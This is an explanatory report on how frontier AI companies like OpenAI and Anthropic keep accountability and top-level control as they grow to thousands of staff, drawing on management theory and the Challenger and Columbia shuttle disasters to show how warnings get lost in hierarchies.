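# Accountability and control in frontier AI companies as they grow to thousands of staff

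## How frontier AI companies have grown and who decides what in them

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do little else. Google, Meta and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, do the same work inside much larger businesses. All of them make decisions that can affect people far outside the company, such as whether to train a more capable model, who may use it and what to do when it misbehaves. At the start of 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic together had fewer than 500 employees, a chief executive could plausibly know most of the people involved in such a decision, but that is no longer possible. Accountability concerns who answers for these decisions once thousands of people work on them, and control concerns whether top managers still know what their company is doing and can change it.

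### Headcount

OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 late that year, and Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 over the same year, according to The Information, a technology news outlet. By March 2026 OpenAI had about 4,500 employees. It planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, with most of the new staff in product development, engineering, research and sales, according to a Financial Times report that cited two unnamed sources and was relayed in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026). OpenAI's progress towards that target is hard to tell. The Information still gave a figure of roughly 4,500 in July, but it may simply not have updated the number. At the end of November OpenAI was advertising more than 800 jobs, according to Business Today's *OpenAI has over 800 job openings*.

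Counts of Anthropic's staff in 2026 differ by more than half. The Information gave around 3,000 in May, and Revelio Labs, a firm that estimates workforces from outside, gave 4,747 for June. A better figure comes from the prospectus Anthropic had to file before it listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites page 228 of the prospectus for a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September, and TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* uses the same number. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from an amended version of the prospectus that headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so it cannot have been much above 1,060 at the start of that period.

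| Anthropic staff | The Information | Revelio Labs | Company filing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2023 | about 300 | 729 | |
| End of 2024 | | 1,341 | below about 1,060 (implied) |
| May or June 2026 | about 3,000 | 4,747 | |
| End of September 2026 | | | about 5,300 |

Revelio's estimates have evidently been too high. They also place 133 Anthropic employees in Sub-Saharan Africa at a median salary of $14,000, and these seem more likely to be contractors or mistaken online profiles than staff. The Information's May figure is probably too low, since it would mean Anthropic hired about 2,300 people in four and a half months. The company's own figure of 5,300 is the one to use.

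Growth this fast also means that most of the staff are new. If Anthropic's headcount rose more than fivefold in 21 months, fewer than one in five of its employees in September 2026 can have been there at the end of 2024. At OpenAI, at most about one in six of the 4,500 employees can have been there in late 2023. Most people at both companies therefore joined after many of the habits and rules they work under were settled, and can learn the reasons for them only from a document or a colleague who remembers.

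The mix of staff has also shifted. The Geek's *ИИ меняет рынок труда* reports that technical departments fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce in a year, while time in meetings rose by 20%. The article is a Russian site's summary of an internal Anthropic report, so it warrants some caution. Headcount understates how much work there is to oversee, because Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Rai's account of the filing.

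### Five terms, and one example

People use "responsible", "accountable" and "in control" almost interchangeably. This does little harm in a company of 300, but the differences matter in a larger one.

Suppose a chatbot's filter blocks requests for help with dangerous chemistry, and pharmacists complain that it blocks them too. A product manager approves a looser setting, and an engineer deploys it on a Friday. On Monday somebody notices that the filter now lets through questions it should block.

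The engineer had responsibility for the change, meaning the duty to do the task properly. The manager had authority, the recognised power to take the decision. Authority over a particular decision, such as starting a training run or releasing a model, is also called a decision right. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to answer for a decision, with consequences if the answer is inadequate. Here it might lie with the manager or with the vice-president who put the manager in charge of the filter. If the company never settled which, each can blame the other.

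Control here means top management's ability to know what the organisation is doing and to change it. The chief executive has control over the filter if she learns of the looser setting in time and her order to tighten it takes effect in the product. Traceability means that an investigator can find out who made the decision, when, and on what evidence. In the example, a ticket with the manager's name, the date and the pharmacists' complaints attached might be enough.

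A company can have any of these without the others. A complete log of Friday's change makes the decision traceable even if nobody has to answer for it. A chief executive who hears of the problem by luck and reverses the change within the hour has exercised control, even if she never learns who approved it. The worst combination is accountability without authority, as when the company dismisses the manager for a change that the sales department had left her no real power to refuse.

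### One model, from training run to incident

On the day of Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", in a message reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. To keep such a promise, a company has to act on it at several points in a model's training and deployment, with different people involved each time. Companies' safety frameworks (published rules on which model capabilities call for which safeguards) assign some of these decisions. The details vary between companies, but the general process is much the same at all of them.

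Developing a new model begins with a large training run. Researchers propose the model's design, the data and the size of the run. Infrastructure engineers work out when enough computers will be free, security staff must prepare to protect the finished model from theft, and safety staff may forecast what the model will be able to do. The head of research or the chief executive normally approves the run, because it uses a large part of the company's computers for weeks or months.

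Much of this decision, though, is made years earlier, when executives, finance staff and lawyers sign contracts for computing power. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Most of its cloud agreements are noncancelable, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. A manager who wants to hold back a run has to find other work for machines that the company pays for either way. A pause is still possible, but the person deciding in the week of the run has less freedom than the organisation chart suggests.

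The next step is internal deployment, when the company's own staff and systems start to use the model, before any public release or without one. This is probably the easiest decision in the chain to make without noticing. A research team lets colleagues try a promising early version, some engineers begin to write code with it, and within weeks other teams depend on it. There is no launch date or customer, so nobody has to call a meeting about it. Researchers and infrastructure engineers are always involved, security staff usually are, and safety staff are if the rules require it. Lawyers and directors may not hear about it.

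Citing the filing, Rai reports that Anthropic's staff use Claude to run experiments, produce training data, automate evaluations and safety audits, and write and review code. A model used internally therefore helps build and check its successor.

The safety assessment may run alongside internal use or after it. Safety staff, sometimes with outside testers, measure whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks and how it behaves when nobody has told it to do harm. Security staff assess the protections around it. The researchers who trained the model know it best, so the testers depend on them for explanations and fixes, which is a problem if the testers are supposed to be independent. A senior safety or research manager then signs a judgement on whether the safeguards are good enough. If product staff have already set a launch date, they have in effect also decided how long the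 testing can last.

Decisions about public release involve the most people. Product staff propose a date, a price and a set of customers; lawyers check contracts and regulation; security staff prepare for misuse; and safety staff present their findings, often in summary. The chief executive usually has the last word, and a board committee may review the decision. The commercial cost of caution is plainest at this stage. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value. Release also rarely happens all at once. A company may begin with a few selected customers, widen access, then raise usage limits or relax a filter, and senior people tend to give the later steps less attention than the launch.

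The decisions described above mostly go up to senior staff on a timetable, with papers prepared in advance. An incident starts when an on-call engineer, a customer or an outsider notices something odd, and the most important decision of the first hour may be whether to alert anyone else. After that, security staff investigate, the product team restricts access or goes back to an older version, and researchers try to explain what the model did. Lawyers work out whom the company must tell. The chief executive, and in serious cases the board, decide whether to suspend the model altogether, based on an account that several people have already relayed.

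Hardly anyone besides the chief executive and perhaps a few deputies takes part in all of these decisions. The people making each decision mostly treat the results of earlier ones as settled. For example, those at the release meeting see a summary of the assessment and may not know which tests the assessors dropped for lack of time.

### Boards and trusts

Above the chief executive stand the bodies that can replace him, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both built unusual ones.

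A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation appoints and can remove those directors. The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees the safety of model development and release. It can require further safeguards or halt a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. OpenAI agreed to this in its settlement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a member from May 2024, when the company created it, until that September. The Information lists eight directors in July 2026, including Altman,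 Kolter and the chairman, Bret Taylor. When the new structure took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the board of the business, so the power to remove the company's directors was largely held by those same directors. The committee's power to halt a release looks like the stronger check.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it divides power over its board between a trust and its founders. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, whose special share lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Tech Portal puts that majority at four of seven. The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Four founders are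 enough to decide an ordinary issue, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. NDTV Profit explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and can act only through its choice of directors.

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) pointed out in October that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since a resignation in May. That left three directors from the trust and three others, and under the company's rules at the time the chief executive could break a tie. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according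 to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Who controls powerful AI?*. According to the same report, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee that nominates directors, which Nasdaq allows because the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company".

Google and Meta develop AI in units inside much larger companies. At the end of 2024 Alphabet, Google's parent, had about 183,000 employees and Meta about 74,000, and neither company's annual report counts AI staff separately. Musk has merged xAI with his rocket company SpaceX (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*), which has about 22,000 employees according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong (*Công ty lên sàn chứng khoán, hàng nghìn nhân viên*). The boards of such companies divide their time between model releases and other business, such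 as advertising, phones or rockets. But large companies already have experienced lawyers, auditors and security departments, which OpenAI and Anthropic have had to build while growing.

None of these directors or trustees is present when a research team shares an early model with colleagues or when an on-call engineer decides not to wake anyone. They depend on what the chief executive tells them, and the chief executive depends on what several thousand staff report upwards. Growth therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the people at the top can still control the company, meaning that they learn what is happening in time and their orders reach staff unchanged. The second is whether, after something goes wrong, anyone can still trace the decision to the person who made it and the evidence they had.

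## How many people and layers a top manager can control

The chief executive of a company with 5,000 staff can speak regularly with only a few of them, so she directs the rest through managers. How well this works depends partly on the span of control, which is the number of people who report directly to one manager, and on the number of layers in the reporting chain between her and the staff who do the work. For a given headcount, smaller spans mean more layers. Writers on management have argued for about a century over how small a span should be, and several have proposed a specific number.

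### Counting relationships

The best-known argument for small spans of control is arithmetical. Graicunas (1937), in *Relationship in Organization*, a chapter first published in 1933, argued that managers underestimate their load because they count only their subordinates and not the relationships involved. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, Graicunas counts six relationships. Two are Tom's dealings with each man alone. Two more arise when Tom sees them together, because each behaves differently in front of the other. The last two are the men's opinions of each other, which Tom has to bear in mind when he gives them joint work.

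A manager with n subordinates has n single relationships, one with each. The subordinates have n(n − 1) "cross" relationships, the opinions they hold of each other. Each subordinate can also belong to 2^(n−1) − 1 different groups with at least one colleague, which adds n(2^(n−1) − 1) group relationships. The total is n(2^(n−1) + n − 1), which is 5 + 20 + 75 = 100 for five subordinates and 8 + 56 + 1,016 = 1,080 for eight. Adding a fifth subordinate more than doubles the total, from 44 to 100. Graicunas concluded that a manager should have at most five direct subordinates, and most probably only four.

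The formula is correct, but the limit doesn't follow from it. Most of the 1,080 relationships are groups that may never meet. Graicunas's second table counts each pair and each group only once, which lowers the totals to 41 for five subordinates and 283 for eight. More seriously, he more or less assumed the limit. He supposed that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the figures for four subordinates.

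Graicunas's exception for routine work has held up better. He wrote that if subordinates work independently, the cross and group relationships hardly matter and a manager can supervise more people. A British general in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them commanded similar infantry brigades and had no regular dealings with each other. A manager whose staff answer separate customer complaints is in a similar position. But the heads of research, security, safety and product at a frontier AI company all work on the same model and can each delay the others, so the exception doesn't apply to their chief executive.

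### Fewer subordinates, more layers

Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, objected that the advice to keep spans narrow contradicts the equally sensible-sounding advice to keep few levels between a question and the person who can settle it. Neither principle helps to choose between the two, as his example of a small health department shows. One consultant finds all eleven employees reporting to the health officer, who is busy with the details of clinic treatments, and recommends appointing a chief inspector and a head nurse. Another finds both posts already in place and recommends abolishing them because they slow down every approval.

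Simon also complained that advocates of narrow spans had suggested "three, five, even eleven" subordinates without explaining how they chose the number. Graicunas did give a reason, though not a good one, so the complaint is a little unfair to him.

The table gives the number of people a company can hold, including the chief executive, if every manager has the same span.

| Span | Three levels below the chief executive | Four levels | Five levels | Six levels |
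| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 85 | 341 | 1,365 | 5,461 |
| 5 | 156 | 781 | 3,906 | 19,531 |
| 6 | 259 | 1,555 | 9,331 | 55,987 |
| 8 | 585 | 4,681 | 37,449 | 299,593 |
| 9 | 820 | 7,381 | 66,430 | 597,871 |

A company can absorb growth by adding a layer or by widening its spans, and a slightly wider span makes room for many more people. With spans of eight, Anthropic's roughly 300 staff at the end of 2023 would have fitted into three levels. Its 5,300 staff in September 2026 would slightly overflow four, but an average span of about 8.3 would avoid a fifth. OpenAI could fit the 8,000 people it planned for into four levels with spans of about 9.2. On this arithmetic, Anthropic could have grown almost eighteenfold while adding only one or two levels.

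Real spans are probably narrower than this. Pave (2026), a company that sells pay data, reports an average of 2.51 direct reports per manager at companies with up to 25 employees and 5.80 at companies with more than 1,000. At a uniform span of 5.8, four levels below the chief executive hold about 1,370 people, so a company of 5,300 needs five. Everyone except the chief executive has one boss, so the number of managers is roughly the headcount divided by the average span. The company would therefore need about 910 managers at a span of 5.8, compared with 660 at a span of eight.

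In Simon's account, layers slow decisions because two people in different branches can settle a matter officially only by taking it up to a superior they share and waiting for the answer to come back down. A company with spans of eight and four levels below the chief executive has 4,096 people at the bottom. For any one of them, the chief executive is the only superior shared with seven-eighths of the others. Companies reduce this problem by putting people who work together in the same branch. But safety staff and product staff usually sit in different branches for good reason, so a disagreement between them may have to go up several levels before anyone can settle it.

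### What gets lost between layers

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, modeled how control weakens as layers are added. He defined control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If *a* is the same at every layer, the fraction of the top manager's intentions carried out after *k* layers is *a*^*k*. With *a* at 0.9, that is 0.73 after three layers, 0.66 after four and 0.59 after five. The rest is control loss, the share of an instruction or a piece of information that disappears or changes on the way.

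At spans of eight, a company that grows from 585 people to 4,681 adds only one layer and loses only another seven percentage points of control. Most of the loss had already happened by the time it had 585 people. The result depends far more on *a*. If *a* is 0.8, only 0.41 of control survives four layers. Fast growth may well lower *a*, because managers and their staff haven't worked together for long.

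Williamson used the model to explain why firms don't grow indefinitely. Each extra layer multiplies the number of workers by the span s but multiplies useful work by only a times s, where a is less than 1. The company still pays every worker in full, so at some point another layer adds more in wages than in revenue.

The most profitable company size in this model is very sensitive to a. Suppose each manager has eight direct reports, pay rises by half at each level up, and a worker who did exactly what the chief executive intended would bring in twice his wage after other costs. If a is 0.9, profit is highest with four levels below the chief executive, or 4,681 people. If a is 0.95, it is highest with nine levels, or about 153 million people. A company is unlikely to know its own a to within five percentage points, so the model is a poor guide to how large a company can safely be.

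The model also makes the strong assumptions that the loss is equal at each layer and cumulative, and that nobody further along repairs it. In support, Williamson cited an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which people copied a drawing of an owl one after another, each from the previous copy. After eighteen copies, the drawing was recognisably a cat. A company can do better because the original message is still available. The chief executive can send one memo to all 5,000 staff, or visit a team four levels down and ask what they think she wants. The memo conveys her words unchanged, though staff may still disagree about what it requires them to do.

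Later economists disagreed about how much monitoring can achieve. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) argued that control loss need not limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when their supervisor is checking on them, though it may if they can. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, reply that Camacho and White refuted this mathematically in 1981. Even if Calvo and Wellisz are right, surprise checks mainly deal with shirking. The control loss Williamson described occurs even if every employee wants what the chief executive wants, because people misunderstand each other and have to leave things out of what they pass on.

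Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could keep errors small enough for a firm to grow without limit. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also reject this, arguing that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. That seems right for copied drawings but too hasty for companies, where a team leader who doubts her manager's version of an order can read the original.

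Their own contribution is to let the quality of communication change over time. In their simulation, every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even those with no formal hierarchy and those in a perfectly stable environment. This is a conjecture supported by a simulation, so it shouldn't worry anyone much by itself. Their definition of "uncontrollable" is more useful. An organisation is uncontrollable when control has fallen so far that the superior lacks the information to diagnose the problem and therefore can't fix it. A chief executive in that position may not realise that anything is wrong.

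Williamson's model can also be used to compare narrower spans with fewer layers. A manager with fewer subordinates has more time for each, so a, the share of intentions that survives each layer, should rise as spans narrow. Consider a company of about 5,000 with spans of eight, four levels and a at 0.9, which leaves 66% of the top manager's intentions. With spans of four, it would need six levels, and each layer would have to lose less than 7% to preserve the same share. With spans of 17, it would need only three levels, and each could lose 13%. Whether a manager with 17 subordinates loses more than that presumably depends on how much their work interlocks, as in Graicunas's exception.

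### Sending up only the exceptions

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models a company in which most problems should never reach the top manager, unlike Williamson's, in which she tries to direct everything. In the model, it is hard to find the person who knows the answer to a given problem, so production workers learn to solve the common and easy ones and pass the rest to a specialist above them. The specialist passes on what he can't solve, so each layer deals with rarer problems than the one below.

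Suppose that each of the 4,096 people at the bottom of a four-level company meets one problem a day, and that they and each layer of managers solve 90% of the problems that reach them and pass the rest up. One problem in ten thousand then reaches the chief executive, or about two in a working week. At that rate she can run a very large company, and adding a layer of managers makes her job easier.

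For this to work, staff must recognise an exception. An engineer who mistakes a new kind of failure for a familiar one will apply the familiar fix and close the ticket, and nobody above her will hear of it. If staff at each of four layers recognise a problem meant for the chief executive nine times out of ten, she hears of 66% of such problems, the same figure as Williamson's. At that rate, a company can handle ordinary work well while a third of the problems that most need her attention never reach her.

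Recognising an exception takes experience, and most staff at a company growing as fast as Anthropic are too new to have much of it. Long service also helps less in AI than it would in a bank, because some of the problems are new to everyone. Written rules can help by listing the events that staff must always report upwards, but somebody has to think of those events in advance.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) say in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that early empirical work has confirmed many of the main implications of knowledge-based hierarchy models. They helped develop these models, so their assessment isn't independent.

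### Evidence from large firms

*The Flattening Firm* (2006), by Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf, used surveys of about 300 large American companies by the consultancy Hewitt Associates, covering 1986 to 1999. It found that the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive had risen and that fewer levels separated the chief executive from the heads of divisions. Wulf's later article, *The Flattened Firm: Not as Advertised* (2012), drew on interviews and on data about how chief executives spend their time. It found that chief executives who had removed a layer were often more involved in decisions below them, nearly the opposite of the usual interpretation that companies were flattening to push decisions downwards.

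Removing a layer of management can increase the top manager's control, at least over the matters she chooses to follow. But she neglects other matters as a result, and the managers who used to make the decisions she takes over lose that authority.

*Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) covers whole companies instead of only the top. Ewens and Giroud used online résumés to track job moves at more than 3,100 listed US firms from 2016 to 2023. If people often move from job A to job B but rarely back, B probably ranks above A. Jobs with frequent moves in both directions probably belong to the same layer. By this method, the average firm has ten layers, and hierarchies have become flatter over time.

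The ten layers are not comparable with the four or five levels in the table above, because Ewens and Giroud group jobs by rank and can't observe who reports to whom. A junior and a senior engineer may count as two layers even if they have the same boss.

Firms with more layers of management were more profitable and had less volatile share prices and operations, but they also had higher overheads and lower revenue per employee. They produced more patents, though not better ones. Drug companies added layers after the Covid-19 pandemic raised demand for their products, and companies removed layers after adopting AI. Both changes fit Garicano's theory that a company needs fewer specialists in the middle when workers can get answers easily. Of these results, steadier operations come closest to a measure of control. Middle managers might make operations steadier by catching problems early, or steady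 businesses might simply be able to afford more middle managers. In either case, we still don't know whether a chief executive would hear about a dangerous model in time.

*The Management of Knowledge Work*, a study of architectural design teams, gives more direct evidence on managers' attention. Managers were heavily involved at the start of a project and less so as it went on, and those with higher workloads were less able to stay involved. If the same is true of AI projects, a manager with too many teams will tend to know more about the plan for a model than about what happened later.

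### Google without managers, and later flattening

Google tried a very wide span when it had about 400 employees, though accounts differ on the details. Garvin's *How Google Sold Its Engineers on Management* (2013) says the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, eliminated engineering managers in 2002. Outlook Business' *Why manage?* dates the plan to July 2001 and credits it partly to Wayne Rosing, the head of engineering, who thought his managers were good engineers but not good managers. Gizmodo says the people who lost their jobs were about half a dozen project managers. *Larry Page*, a profile of Page, says Rosing told some 130 engineers that they would all report to him.

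The experiment lasted a few months. The engineers formally reported to Rosing, but according to Garvin, too many of them went to Page with questions about expense reports and quarrels between colleagues. Business Insider's *How managing at Google is different from almost anywhere else* adds that Page couldn't handle all the requests for help with decisions and careers. Similarly, the health officer in Simon's example had no time for planning because he was handling clinic details. Without a middle layer to handle common problems, engineers escalated them as if they were exceptions.

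In 2009 Google, which had once seen managers as bureaucracy, began an internal study called Project Oxygen to find out whether managers mattered, and concluded that they did. The World Economic Forum's *8 skills Google looks for in its managers* (2015) summarises the lesson as being that a good manager is key to a happy and productive team. That finding is worthwhile, but it doesn't establish control, because a happy and productive team can work quickly on something its chief executive has never heard of.

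*The myth of the flat start-up* (Lee, 2022) found a similar trade-off in young companies. Flatter ones can do better creatively, but they risk haphazard execution and commercial failure because directing everyone overwhelms their few managers. Lee also explained that employees without managers may compete for projects, and that male employees, who are usually the majority, tend to gain influence and take the most promising ones (World Economic Forum, 2022). Some people in a flat company therefore still have more influence than others, but it's harder to tell who they are, which is bad for both accountability and control.

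Large technology firms have been removing managers. In March 2023, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff that the company would remove several layers of management and ask many managers to go back to individual work. He expected this to make information flow faster between the people doing the work and their superiors. He wanted managers to have no more than about ten direct reports, but many had only a few. He said this had made sense when Meta was growing faster and needed managers with room to take on new people.

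Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told staff in September 2024 to raise the ratio of individual workers to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. He complained about meetings to prepare for other meetings, and about lines of managers who each felt they had to review a topic before it could move on. CNBC reported in August 2025 that Google had 35% fewer managers of small teams than a year earlier.

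Small companies seem to have done the same. Gusto's *The Manager Mass Exodus*, based on data from the payroll company's customers, reports that the number of individual workers per manager doubled between 2022 and 2024.

The targets at Amazon and Google are based on the number of managers, which is easy to count. They don't show whether executives learned of problems sooner or whether fewer of their instructions got lost. Zuckerberg's claim about information is plausible, but the number of layers removed doesn't test it. A test could, for example, compare how long an engineer's first report of a fault took to reach a senior manager before and after the change.

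The most extreme case is Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that he had about 60 direct reports. Graicunas's formula gives some 35 billion billion relationships for a span of 60, so it is a poor measure of a manager's workload. Meeting each report for half an hour a week would take 30 hours, but Huang doesn't hold regular one-to-one meetings and prefers to discuss problems in front of the whole group. This presumably suits experienced executives who run their own departments and need little individual help from him. It would probably have failed at Google in 2001, because the engineers there wanted help with their expenses.

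### Whether there is a fixed limit

Managers have limited attention, so the number of people they can supervise depends on how closely their subordinates' work is connected, how often those subordinates need help, and whether the subordinates can tell when a problem is beyond them. No fixed limit holds for every manager. Graicunas's limit of four or five depends on an assumption he didn't justify, and Nvidia has prospered with a span more than ten times as wide. About five to ten seems reasonable for managers whose teams depend on each other, though this range is based more on common practice than on research.

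A frontier AI company has reasons to keep spans of control towards the lower end, at least in the teams that train, test and secure its models. The work is interdependent, many of the staff are new, and a missed exception could do serious damage. Korn Ferry's *A Full House of Direct Reports* warns that wider spans leave less time for coaching. This matters because new staff learn what counts as an exception partly from their managers.

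The speed of growth may be a tighter constraint than size. At an average span of eight, a company that grows from 1,060 people to 5,300 in 21 months, roughly as Anthropic did, goes from needing about 130 managers to about 660. It has to find about 25 new managers a month, and by the end at least four in five have managed there for less than two years. Larger spans reduce the number of new managers needed but give each of them more people to manage. Whatever the span, the company is short of people who already know how it works.

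## How warnings get lost on the way up

Control loss affects warnings as well as orders. Everyone has reason to listen to the person who gives an order, but a warning often starts with a junior employee who isn't certain that anything is wrong, and each manager above her can stop it.

### The path of a warning

In the earlier example of the loosened chemistry filter, somebody first has to notice the problem. On Monday, a reviewer reading a small sample of conversations finds four in which the chatbot answered questions it should have refused, though a different sample might have contained none.

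She then has to decide that the matter is worth raising. She knows somebody loosened the filter on purpose, but not by how much, so the four answers may be what the product manager intended. If she joined three months ago, she has little to compare them with.

She also needs someone to take her warning to. The product manager approved the change, the safety team wrote the rule on dangerous chemistry, and the security team handles misuse. Each could reasonably send her to one of the others. The product manager is the easiest to find, but he also has the most reason to hope she is wrong.

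He may not believe her, because she has only four conversations to go on and his chart shows that pharmacists' complaints have fallen by more than half. Even if he takes her seriously, her warning still has to reach the vice-president who could restore the old setting. He mentions "a few edge cases" in his weekly update, but his director leaves them out of a summary covering thirty products. The vice-president never hears of them, even though nobody has lied or broken a rule.

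Sending every concern to the chief executive wouldn't solve this. If each of 5,000 employees raised one a month, the chief executive would receive about 240 every working day. Managers have to discard most concerns before anyone knows which are serious.

### What a second channel adds

If each of four layers has an 80% chance of passing on a serious warning, the warning has a 41% chance of reaching the top, as with orders in Williamson's model. A second channel with four equally reliable layers of its own, such as a hotline run by the legal department, would raise that chance to 65% if the two channels were independent. Each channel fails 59% of the time, so both would fail 0.59 × 0.59 = 35% of the time.

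Real channels are rarely independent, because they share people. The same reviewer decides whether to use either channel, and both may end at the same vice-president. If the two channels share two of their four steps, the warning arrives only 56% of the time.

Reporting channels can also fail together even when they have no people in common. If the safety team and the product team both judge the filter by the chart of complaints, both will dismiss the four conversations. A launch date can also make people across the company reluctant to hear bad news in the same week.

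Shortening a channel works about as well as adding one. If each layer has a 0.8 probability of passing a warning on, a warning that skips two of the four layers arrives 64% of the time. However, the senior person who receives it also receives more trivial complaints. The 0.8 is only an illustration, and the true probability must depend heavily on how clear the warning is and who gives it.

### Challenger

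The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers investigated the accident and published its report in June 1986.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any previous flight. Much colder weather was forecast. On a conference call, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, disputed the advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to discuss it privately and took about thirty. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers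 then decided to recommend launch, without polling the engineers.

The engineers were right about the cold, but they hadn't presented their best evidence. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, and one of those had launched at 75°F, so temperature seemed to matter little. The commission later added the flights without damage and found that all four launches below 65°F had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones.

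The warning then stopped at Marshall. Neither the manager of the shuttle programme nor the NASA official who made the final launch decision learned that Thiokol's engineers had objected. They also didn't know that Marshall had placed a formal constraint on launches in 1985 because of the O-rings and had waived it for six flights in a row. The commission criticised Marshall's managers for tending to contain serious problems instead of passing them on.

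After years of work on the documents and interviews, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. The rules let them settle a technical dispute at their own level, and they believed they had.

Part of Vaughan's explanation of how conscientious people came to accept so much danger is normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of results that depart from what the design predicted. Engineers first found eroded O-rings in 1981, although the design predicted no erosion. They studied the damage, explained it and judged it acceptable, then compared the next case with that one. By 1985 they were accepting much worse damage as an understood risk.

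Structural secrecy is the way an organisation's structure keeps people from knowing things, even if nobody means to hide them. Specialists write documents that outsiders can't easily interpret, and each level of review sees a shorter version than the level below it. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center told headquarters about O-ring erosion in 1985, but officials there did not understand how serious it was.

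Vaughan's account explains the years before the accident better than the evening before it. Two Marshall managers knew that the engineers had objected strongly, and could have told the programme manager whether or not a rule required it. But if she is broadly right, replacing those managers would not have been enough to prevent a second accident.

### Columbia

The second accident happened seventeen years later. On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit its left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven crew members died.

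Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch and wanted the military to photograph Columbia's wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, counted three separate requests for pictures, all of which failed. The requests came from different people, but they all depended on the same few shuttle managers. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures, found nobody who said they had one, and ended the effort.

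The engineers needed pictures to find out whether the damage was dangerous, but the managers wanted evidence of danger before asking for pictures. The Board noted that this reversed the usual rule that someone must show that a flight is safe. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, drafted an email calling the managers' refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it. He told investigators that he did not want to jump the chain of command.

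The engineers did brief managers on their analysis. One slide gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches and the volume of the pieces used in earlier tests as 3 cubic inches, so the tests provided very little evidence about this strike. The comparison was at the bottom of a crowded page, and the Board thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that lives were at stake.

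Foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which the Board had pictures, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The Board consulted Vaughan and devoted a chapter to the parallels with Challenger. New managers had repeated the old pattern, which supports Vaughan's explanation over one based on individual misconduct. The Board also recommended a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme.

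### Why staff stay silent

In a 1996 study, Amy Edmondson, a Harvard organisational researcher, compared drug errors in eight hospital units. The units with better leadership and closer teamwork had higher recorded error rates, which she attributed to their staff being more willing to report mistakes. If a chief executive receives few warnings, that is therefore weak evidence that the company has few problems.

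Edmondson's 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company introduced her measure of psychological safety, a shared belief that team members can safely take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error. Teams that scored higher were more likely to seek help and discuss mistakes. This is a correlation, so teams may feel safe because they handle mistakes well.

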